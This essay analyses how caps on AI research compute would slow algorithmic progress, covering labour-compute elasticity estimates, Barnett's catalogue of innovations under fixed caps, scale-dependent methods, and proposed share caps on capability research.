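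These ceilings shrink in proportion to compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, a company left with a fifth of its research compute would need unlimited labour to get back to its old speed. Below 0.7, no amount of labour would be enough. 0.7 is therefore a useful threshold for a regulator considering a fivefold cut.

Davidson thinks the true elasticity for AI research is higher than these estimates. Economists usually measure it over a year or so, in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and he would not trust the result when labour rises a thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks. The estimates also count only additional workers, whereas AI labour can become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the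 median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Davidson's most interesting argument is that freezing compute does not freeze the number of experiments, because a company whose methods become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better methods do not increase their number. Davidson answers that progress in methods did not slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is decent evidence against the sceptic's view, though research labour grew a great deal over the same decade and may have hidden some of the effect of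 that shrinking capacity.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. Researchers with unlimited time could shrink their experiments, end them early and optimise every layer of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few savings of that size to find. The researchers also need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and nobody has tested his intuition that any ceiling below tenfold is implausible.

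He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Within his range for ρ, a fivefold cut in compute would reduce research effort to 42–45% of its old level if labour stayed the same. To undo the cut, the company would need eleven times its labour if ρ is −0.2, or five times if ρ is 0. So even a leading critic of the bottleneck argument should expect a large compute cut to slow research considerably, unless AI supplies a great deal of extra labour.

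### AI researchers need chips too

A company that loses chips keeps its human researchers but can run fewer AI researchers. If AI does all the research and a regulator cuts the company's total compute to a fifth, research labor and compute for experiments both fall to a fifth, and so does research effort. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute doesn't affect this result, because labor has become as scarce as compute.

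This reasoning fits an informal estimate from an online forum that cutting compute to a fifth slows algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if the researchers are human and about 3.5 if they are automated. A standard model with an elasticity of 1, equal weights and the λ of 0.79 used in the earlier examples gives almost the same factors, 1.9 and 3.6, but this match adds no new evidence about the elasticity.

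AI research labour already uses a noticeable amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day. Under a hardware cap, running these agents leaves fewer chips for the experiments they are supposed to run.

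A freeze works differently from a cut, because better methods let the same chips supply more AI labour over time. The earlier calculation found that this labour removes nearly two thirds of β, the exponent that makes a frozen company slow down, but it assumed an elasticity of 1. Whitfill and Wu found that if the elasticity is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits research effort, and AI labour no longer weakens the freeze. If it is above 1, all of λ offsets β. At the λ-to-β ratio of 0.95 estimated for OpenAI, AI labour would then cancel 95% of β, and a freeze would eventually do almost nothing to slow the improvement of methods.

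Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without more chips or human staff. They avoided relying on σ by asking how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They calculated that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from Claude, which works out to 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. They published in September, before METR reported on Anthropic.

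### What the companies' records show

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on what happens when research labour grows much faster than usual. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

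The finding that capabilities now advance about twice as fast compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for it comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

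METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR observed labour and compute rising together at Anthropic, which was under no cap and whose spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. These observations therefore don't rule out a compute bottleneck or show that a cap would achieve little. METR's confidence also concerns training compute, whereas Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute used for experiments. Growth in experimental compute may have sped up even if growth in training compute did not. Tadepalli uses a formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and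 0.45 for compute, which implies that a fivefold cut in research compute would halve the speed of progress in methods.

The METR result gives a rough lower bound on the elasticity σ. Suppose AI labour caused all of the two- to threefold speed-up in methods that Cotra inferred, while research compute stayed on its old path. If labour and compute have equal weights, a σ of 0.5 allows at most a twofold speed-up, and a threefold speed-up requires a σ of at least 0.61. This would rule out Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero. The bound is weaker if Tadepalli is right about research compute.

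Turning a bound into an estimate would require knowing how much labour AI has added, and the figures differ widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in a survey and, more recently, a gain of about twelvefold informally. A doubling of research effort on unchanged compute would fit an elasticity of 1, above the 0.7 line, if AI has quadrupled labour, and an elasticity of about 0.55, below the line, if AI has multiplied labour by twelve.

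Anthropic has more of the relevant data but has not published it. According to METR, the company said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone designing a compute cap would want to see. Midway through the process, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

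*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That month, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot, so the record high doesn't establish whether agents get more out of each chip. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

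The follow-up of 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers agent use, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the follow-up's main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models. Better serving code is one way labour can reduce the need for chips, so agents seem to be weak at a kind of work that a capped company would especially need.

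These success rates measure how well AI replaces human labour, not how much research OpenAI could do with fewer chips. The closest example of a restriction in OpenAI's data is from August, when the company limited work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so the total hardly changed. One week of chip allocations can't show how much progress OpenAI lost, but it suggests that researchers soon move chips freed by a narrow restriction to other research.

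### Experiments that would measure the elasticity

None of this evidence comes from a company whose compute fell while its labour did not. Cunningham and colleagues, who call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, propose that companies create such cases by giving their research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing the teams' progress. Because the amounts are random, the result would not depend on whether the best teams also attract the most chips, a problem that affects any study of companies' ordinary spending.

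Such an experiment is expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people between teams. Or it could survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answer about doubling both gives λ, the return to research effort as a whole. The other two answers then give the weights and the elasticity.

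Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to reveal the elasticity, however. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell those increases apart. Questions or trials about larger changes would distinguish the elasticities much better. If a team had a fifth of its usual compute and ten times its usual labour, its research effort should be 0.39 times its old level with an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 times with an elasticity of 1 and 3.72 times with an elasticity of 2.58.

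With AI agents, the company could afford to increase labour tenfold for at least a few teams. It would have to give the agents a separate compute budget, or they would use chips that the teams need for experiments. A trial of a few weeks would measure only the short-run elasticity, before teams have reorganised around their new resources. It would therefore probably make a cap look more effective than it would be over several years. To distinguish the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model, the company would have to repeat the trial as its training runs grow and see whether teams need more compute each time to make the same progress.

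## How much past progress would a fixed compute cap have prevented?

A rough substitute for trials inside AI companies is to count how many of the methods in successful models would have fitted under a given cap, based on how much compute their inventors used. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 pretraining innovations. He concluded that caps alone, like chip export controls, would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His table supports a more qualified conclusion, because the share of innovations that fit under a fixed cap falls steeply over time and a few innovations matter far more than the rest.

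### How Barnett counted

Barnett started with Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed the pretraining methods used in these models and their direct predecessors. These methods include ways of cutting text into pieces, changes in network design, and software that spreads one training run over thousands of chips.

For each innovation, he estimated two numbers from the original paper. The first is total operations, the summed training compute of every model in the paper. The second is hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). He has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations.

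Nine innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so the inventors only had to check that it ran faster, which takes a few training steps. These innovations may still have needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, took a negligible number of operations but 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, equal to about 50 H100s.

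The Transformer shows how the counting works. Its inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and a combined capacity of 84.8 TFLOP/s. Their standard model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, and their large one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Barnett puts the total for all the models in the paper, including those that tested one design choice at a time, at 4.0 × 10¹⁹. The machine would need five and a half days at full speed to perform that many operations. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak would need less than five hours.

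### Two caps that bar different things

Barnett highlights two strict caps. One limits operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other limits hardware to eight H100s. He found that each would have barred only about half of the innovations in the catalogue. The Transformer, the most important innovation on the list, falls well within both caps. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, 50 times the Transformer paper's total. A recount from his table gives the following:

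| Cap | Entries barred | What most of the barred entries do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ operations | 15 of 36 | Change the design, data or training objective, tested on whole models |
| Eight H100s | 9 of the 23 with a hardware figure | Spread training over many chips |
| Both together | 22 of 36 | |

The two caps would have blocked almost entirely different innovations. Only two of the 36 exceed both limits, so imposing both caps would have allowed 14.

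The missing hardware figures make the hardware cap look weaker than it is, because ten of those 13 innovations used more than 10²² operations. Eight H100s at 30% of peak perform about 7.6 × 10²² operations a year. The entry that used the most compute, a method that trains a model to predict several words at once, would have taken them five years. A hardware cap permits such a project in principle, but few researchers would start it.

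The effect of an operations cap depends heavily on how often the allowance renews. Under Barnett's example of 10²¹ operations a month, the Transformer paper would have used 4% of one month's allowance, and the multi-word method would have used 32 years' worth.

### Newer innovations used more compute

Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the total number of operations rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

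The share of innovations that would have been possible under the cap of 2 × 10²¹ operations fell over time, which the overall figure of "about half" doesn't show. The cap would have allowed 17 of the 22 innovations from before 2023, four of the six from 2023, and none of the eight from 2024.

Barnett projects that if these trends continue, by 2028 the median innovation will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those needing real training will use 10²⁴ operations. He accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress. The hardware cap would be 125 times looser than his eight-chip cap, and the training cap would be 500 times looser than the GPT-2 cap.

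The effect of a cap depends largely on why this growth in compute happened. If new ideas require 2.5 times as much compute each year, a fixed compute budget supports 60% fewer of them every year, and a freeze on research compute would be severe. But researchers may simply use whatever compute they have. In Barnett's data, the papers with more hardware also used more operations, and five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which developed them on its own chips. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations because none of the researchers was working under a cap.

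The training compute of notable models has grown even faster, at more than fourfold a year, so developing a typical innovation takes a shrinking fraction of the compute used in the largest runs. A cap set slightly below the largest training runs would not affect most work on new methods.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Several omissions make caps look weaker than they would have been. The most obvious is failed experiments, which papers rarely report. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented case. Over two weeks, AI agents tried to reduce the number of training steps that a small language model needs to reach a set loss. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which is equivalent to running eight such chips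 for 73 days. A paper that reported only the winning run would have shown a tiny fraction of this compute. However, the agents were using idle chips and had little reason to limit their compute use.

Barnett usually counts only the first paper on each innovation, which leaves out later tests on larger models and skews the result in the same direction. He does include DeepSeek's test of its own version of multi-word prediction, which used 1.74 × 10²³ operations, nearly half as much as the original paper. He also leaves out the earlier research that each innovation builds on.

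Leaving out closed companies probably also makes caps look weaker, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work at the largest scales. This omission may be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares small models that reach similar benchmark scores and attributes about half of their gain in efficiency to methods specific to one developer. But a secret method doesn't necessarily take a lot of compute, so this result is better evidence of how much is missing than of how a cap would have affected it.

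For post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, it is unclear even whether a cap would have blocked more or fewer innovations than the catalogue implies. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used much less compute, so its innovations may have taken little compute to find, and a cap would then have blocked fewer of them. But companies now spend far more on reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning works badly below a certain scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. If so, caps would be more effective than the catalogue implies, though Forethought concedes that the evidence is only suggestive.

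One omission clearly has the opposite effect, making a cap look more restrictive than it would be. Barnett measured how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. Under a cap, they would use compute more sparingly and look for methods that need less of it.

### A contest with an eight-chip limit

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that Prime Intellect's agents entered, shows what researchers can achieve with limited compute. Contestants train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on exactly eight H100s, which is also Barnett's hardware cap. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. One contributor invented Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The developers of two much larger models, Kimi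 K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement on this fixed hardware costs very roughly $2,500 of human work.

Some of the gains carry over to bigger models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model better than the original GPT-2 for $73, in about three hours on eight H100s (note reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train the original in 2019. Karpathy credits many of his latest improvements to the speedrun, although much of the total saving comes from cheaper hardware.

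The contest is still a poor model of a world under a cap, because its entrants can borrow ideas from people who have more chips. METR traced where each idea came from and attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to ideas taken directly from outside, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest. A cap on everyone would have prevented some of the borrowed ideas but not all, since several took little compute to develop.

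### Innovations that help more at larger scale

So far every innovation has counted equally. Researchers measure how much an innovation helps by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. A gain of 3 means that the new method reaches that level with a third of the compute. An innovation is scale-independent if its gain is the same in small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if the gain changes with the size of the run, usually by growing.

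In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and recorded how soon it matched the final loss of a plain model.

| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
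| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Those two plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first three rows as scale-independent and conclude that models could keep improving even if compute stopped growing. They class the last two, both more efficient forms of the Transformer's attention mechanism, as scale-dependent because they harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one.

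The experiment shows that useful methods exist at small scale, but it is much weaker evidence for classifying them as scale-independent. A scale-independent gain should stay about the same as models grow, yet the combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model doubled in size. The test also did not measure how fast finished models run, which is what multi-query attention is mainly meant to improve. The large gains in the paper, such as 20 to 50 for the Transformer, come from earlier publications.

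Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested scale-dependence more directly. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, all below 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), and the gain is

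gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain at around 10¹⁵ operations and a 29-fold gain at a lower loss, and extrapolated a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels.

By contrast, four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 help about equally at every scale, and not by much. When the researchers reversed all four at once, the curve kept nearly the same slope. Multiplying the changes' separate effects predicts an improvement by a factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33.

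The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into model size. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on small models, and researchers under a compute cap would be more likely to repeat that error.

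### Why counting and weighting disagree

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate for notable models in 2023. The gains multiply, so the shares below use logarithms. The last column comes from Barnett.

| Source of gain since the LSTM | Gain | Share of total | Operations in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 | 72% | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
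| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% | Varies |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

Barnett's count of 36 entries gives the Transformer the same weight as each of three small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues reversed in their test (a different activation function, a different normalisation and rotary embeddings). Weighted by benefit, the Transformer is worth more than everything else combined. A cap that blocked only the other 35 entries would therefore look extremely harmful by Barnett's method, but it would have left most of the efficiency gain intact.

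The compute needed to find an innovation is also a poor guide to the scale at which it helps most. The Transformer took little compute to invent, and the first paper on it already showed a large benefit, with the big version matching a rival system that had used about 50 times the compute. Its advantage then grew enormously in later, larger runs. A limit on training runs would therefore have reduced the Transformer's value, even though a limit on experiments would not have stopped its invention.

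The exact figures are very uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, and an earlier version of the paper gave more than 20,000. The two scale-dependent innovations supply most of the gain in all of these cases, but there may be other such innovations. Forethought points out that mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word, may also be scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 for it, while two other studies found gains of 7 and 20 that keep rising with compute.

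Estimates of progress also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but only a constant twofold gain, with no yearly progress, when compared with ordinary Transformers. Much of the apparent progress from new methods may therefore come from a single older method whose benefit grows as models get larger.

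In a follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach used the NanoGPT speedrun and older replications of GPT-2 to estimate progress at a fixed small scale. With the data held constant, efficiency still improved about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold in the original paper for models that grew over time.

Cunningham and colleagues object to all such historical evidence on the grounds that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. A lasting cap would have given them a reason to search for methods that suit small runs, and nobody knows how many of those exist. If there are few, capability could stall. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better methods stop helping once they need more compute than is available.

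Gundlach and colleagues also warn that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover, since these can look modest in small tests. Their own work is partial evidence against this. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, well within Barnett's hardware cap, and still showed that the Transformer improves faster with scale. They could not determine how much faster, which a company might want to know before committing to an expensive training run.

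### What each cap would have slowed

If regulators had limited every developer to the equivalent of eight H100s from 2017, the cap would have held back the size of models much more than the efficiency of methods. Researchers could still have invented the Transformer and most of the small refinements that followed, but they would have struggled to develop the software that splits a training run across thousands of chips. This software contributes almost nothing to compute-equivalent gain, which counts only operations, but no company could have trained a large model without it.

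A cap on experiments at GPT-2's level, with no limit on final training runs, would also have allowed the Transformer, but it would have blocked the Chinchilla study as it was run. Companies that kept using the old rule to build larger models would have wasted more compute each year, up to the factor of 3.7 by 2023, unless someone found the error with smaller experiments.

Extending that cap to final training runs changes the result for methods fairly little at 2023 compute levels. GPT-2's compute is only 6.5 times below the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues use, so their curve implies that the total efficiency gain would have been about half as large, a loss of roughly one year of progress at 2.1-fold a year. The loss grows as the frontier moves further above the cap. GPT-6 Astra used about 470,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. If the same slopes held that far, which nobody has tested,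 the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be on the order of a hundred times larger at Astra's scale than at GPT-2's. Capability would have suffered far more than methods, because developers would also have lost the 470,000-fold increase in compute itself.

Forethought concludes from this that if most improvements need scale to work well, a limit on the size of training runs should stay effective for longer than its advocates assume. They often worry that a fixed threshold will become less effective as methods improve. Without such a limit, trying to suppress the methods themselves would probably fail, because larger runs make the best ones easier to notice.

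A regulator who wanted to slow the discovery of new methods would need to set a much lower limit on research than on final training runs. Barnett projects that a cap of 10²⁴ operations per project, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, would block about half of the compute-using innovations of 2028. This projection doesn't account for researchers finding ways to use less compute.

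## What would a limit on the share of compute used for research do?

A share cap lets a company keep all its chips and buy more, but limits the percentage it may use for capability research. The limit therefore grows with the company, while a fixed cap becomes tighter every year relative to what companies own. Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published a detailed version of a share cap in November 2026. They want companies to disclose how they use their compute and independent auditors to check the figures. Companies would then move most of their compute out of capability research.

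### The proposed reallocation

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an example company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points that capability research loses, 32 go to customers and only seven to safety and other research. Any compute that helps make AI more capable counts as capability research, even if the same work also improves safety. This includes final training runs, customer conversations that the company later uses for training, and AI agents that help with research. A company therefore can't comply by moving compute from experiments to agents or to a bigger training run.

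### Where the one-year estimate comes from

The 20% in the table is an illustration. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their estimate almost certainly comes from the AI Futures Model, the group's own simulation. Lifland and colleagues used it in August to study minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work. In the simulation, which extends the idea production function, better methods and more training compute produce more capable AI, which then supplies more research labour.

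A share cap cuts the compute for experiments, agents and training runs together. In an informal calculation with a modified version of the model, a tenfold cut in all three makes an intelligence explosion take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The fall in research's share from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, which by the same relationship would make the explosion take about 3.2 times as long. An explosion that would have lasted six months would last about 19 months.

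That calculation holds the company's stock of chips fixed, but under a share cap the stock keeps growing. The delay formula used earlier, ln k / g, allows for this growth. If total compute triples every year, the delay is ln 4.4 / ln 3, or about 1.35 years (16 months). The delay should never be longer than this, even if AI does all the research, because the cap returns the company's research compute to its level of 16 months earlier but leaves the company with its current methods, models and staff. An estimate of one year is therefore plausible, and close to the most that such a cap could achieve.

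Most of the delay would occur in the first year. Suppose that total compute triples yearly, λ/β is the 0.95 estimated for OpenAI, and β is 1. A model trained from scratch one year into the cap would have almost exactly the same effective compute as one trained just before the cap began. The delay would be 12 months at that point and a little over 14 months after two years. (With a β of 0.5, the delays are 11 and 13 months.) In practice, the company could still make some progress in the first year by improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

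After that, progress returns to roughly its old pace, because a share cap lowers the amount of research compute without changing how fast it grows.

### Other growth rates and starting shares

The table gives the delay in months for several growth rates and cuts.

| Yearly growth of total compute | 50% to 15% | 66% to 15% | 80% to 15% | 66% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 21 | 26 | 29 | 45 |
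| Threefold | 13 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
| Fourfold | 10 | 13 | 14 | 22 |

The growth rate of compute matters more than the starting share, at least over the plausible range. If compute triples yearly, starting from 50% (roughly OpenAI's share in 2025) instead of 66% shortens the delay by only three months. Mislabelled work can shorten it by a similar amount. If a company under a 15% cap really uses 20% for capability research, the delay falls from 16 months to 13.

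Growth in compute may well slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time it takes to build more. Growth would then slow from threefold to about 2.1-fold, and the delay from a 15% cap would rise to two years. Epoch AI adds that companies could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute. A share cap would mostly prevent this, although a company could still favour training runs over experiments within its 15%.

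Safety research can also advance capabilities. The August proposal left only 5% of compute for capability research, but Lifland and colleagues assumed that the 25% reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. At threefold growth, this would shorten the delay from 28 months to 21. To discourage companies from doing capability research with their safety compute, they would require them to publish the code and results of their safety work, so that any company that did so would be funding research that also helped its competitors. They would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

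### What the cap leaves free

A company under a 15% cap may add 15 chips to research for every 85 it adds for other purposes. If its total compute triples every year, its research compute returns to its pre-cap level after 16 months and keeps rising. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes an alternative that avoids this by combining a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on each training run. A hard cap works like the freeze discussed earlier, so the delay keeps growing while the cap stays in place.

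Labour is also free to grow. The company can hire as many people as it likes, and although its AI agents count towards the 15%, they need less compute to run as methods improve. Tadepalli combines labour and research compute using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Under this formula, if labour stays the same, the 4.4-fold cut lowers the speed of progress in methods to about 51% of what it was. Restoring the old speed would take 3.4 times as much labour. A company could hardly hire that many researchers, but it might get the extra labour from agents if the compute needed to run them fell quickly. Tadepalli himself thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict research compute.

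In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the compute that serves customers grows 2.7-fold. Revenue would probably grow by less, because prices tend to fall when every company has more to sell, and because customers also pay for better models, which would arrive later.

The company could spend the extra revenue on chips. Suppose its total compute then grew fourfold a year instead of threefold. After two years its research compute would be ten months behind where it would have been without the cap, instead of 16 months, and after about five years it would be ahead of where it would have been. An effect this large seems unlikely, since companies would be competing for a limited supply of chips and data centres, but even a smaller one would work against a policy meant to slow research. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the revenue would go into new hardware.

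### Why a company might accept it

A share cap lets a company keep all its chips and earn money from them by serving customers, whereas a hardware cap takes away chips it has paid for or stops it from buying more. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. He reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and that David Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, has also favoured using more compute for products. Leicht notes that a cynic might expect Meta to suggest this, since it has been better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs.

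Some people who are not ready to slow research today support a similar policy for later. A policy report summarised in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the government first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Under the proposal, companies that pass that point would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

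A share cap also does less damage to a country's position than a hardware cap. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies cut capability research to 15% of their compute while Chinese companies kept theirs at 66%, the United States would still have about twice as much research compute. It would also keep its full advantage in chips for running AI across the economy and, if necessary, in the military. This comparison slightly overstates the American advantage, because American compute is split among several competing companies. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not.

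Companies would still be reluctant to adopt a limit first, since a company that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. Dean and Larsen hope that audited disclosures will help, because a company could use them to prove to its competitors that it had slowed down.

### When the chips go back to research

The cap leaves a company with a growing stock of chips that it could return to research at any time. Suppose the cap ends after two years and capability research immediately returns to 66% of compute. Under the assumptions above, with a β of 1, capability is then a little over 14 months behind where it would have been without the cap. One full-size training run with the methods already available would reduce the delay to six months. Within a year of the cap ending, the company would make about two years' worth of normal progress and be only about six weeks behind. With a β of 0.5, it would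 be ten weeks behind.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the same objection to a different AI Futures Project proposal, in which the United States and China would agree to pause software progress while building up a huge amount of compute. If the deal broke down, that compute would drive a much faster intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues accept that this is a danger for long international agreements, and their plan for one includes a mutual threat to destroy compute. They think the problem matters less for a domestic rule, which would probably not last as long.

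Two things would soften the rebound. First, in Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company returning to its old allocation would have to take away more than three fifths of the compute its customers had been using, which would cost it revenue and perhaps break contracts. Second, a share cap slows the discovery of methods, so fewer untried ideas accumulate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers this a major advantage over rules that delay only training runs. Under those rules, researchers keep improving methods that nobody has yet used in a big model, and China or other competitors could steal those methods in the meantime.

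### Doubts and criticism

Dean and Larsen think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. They say they cannot define capability research sharply, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot greatly improve capabilities through work that falls outside the definition.

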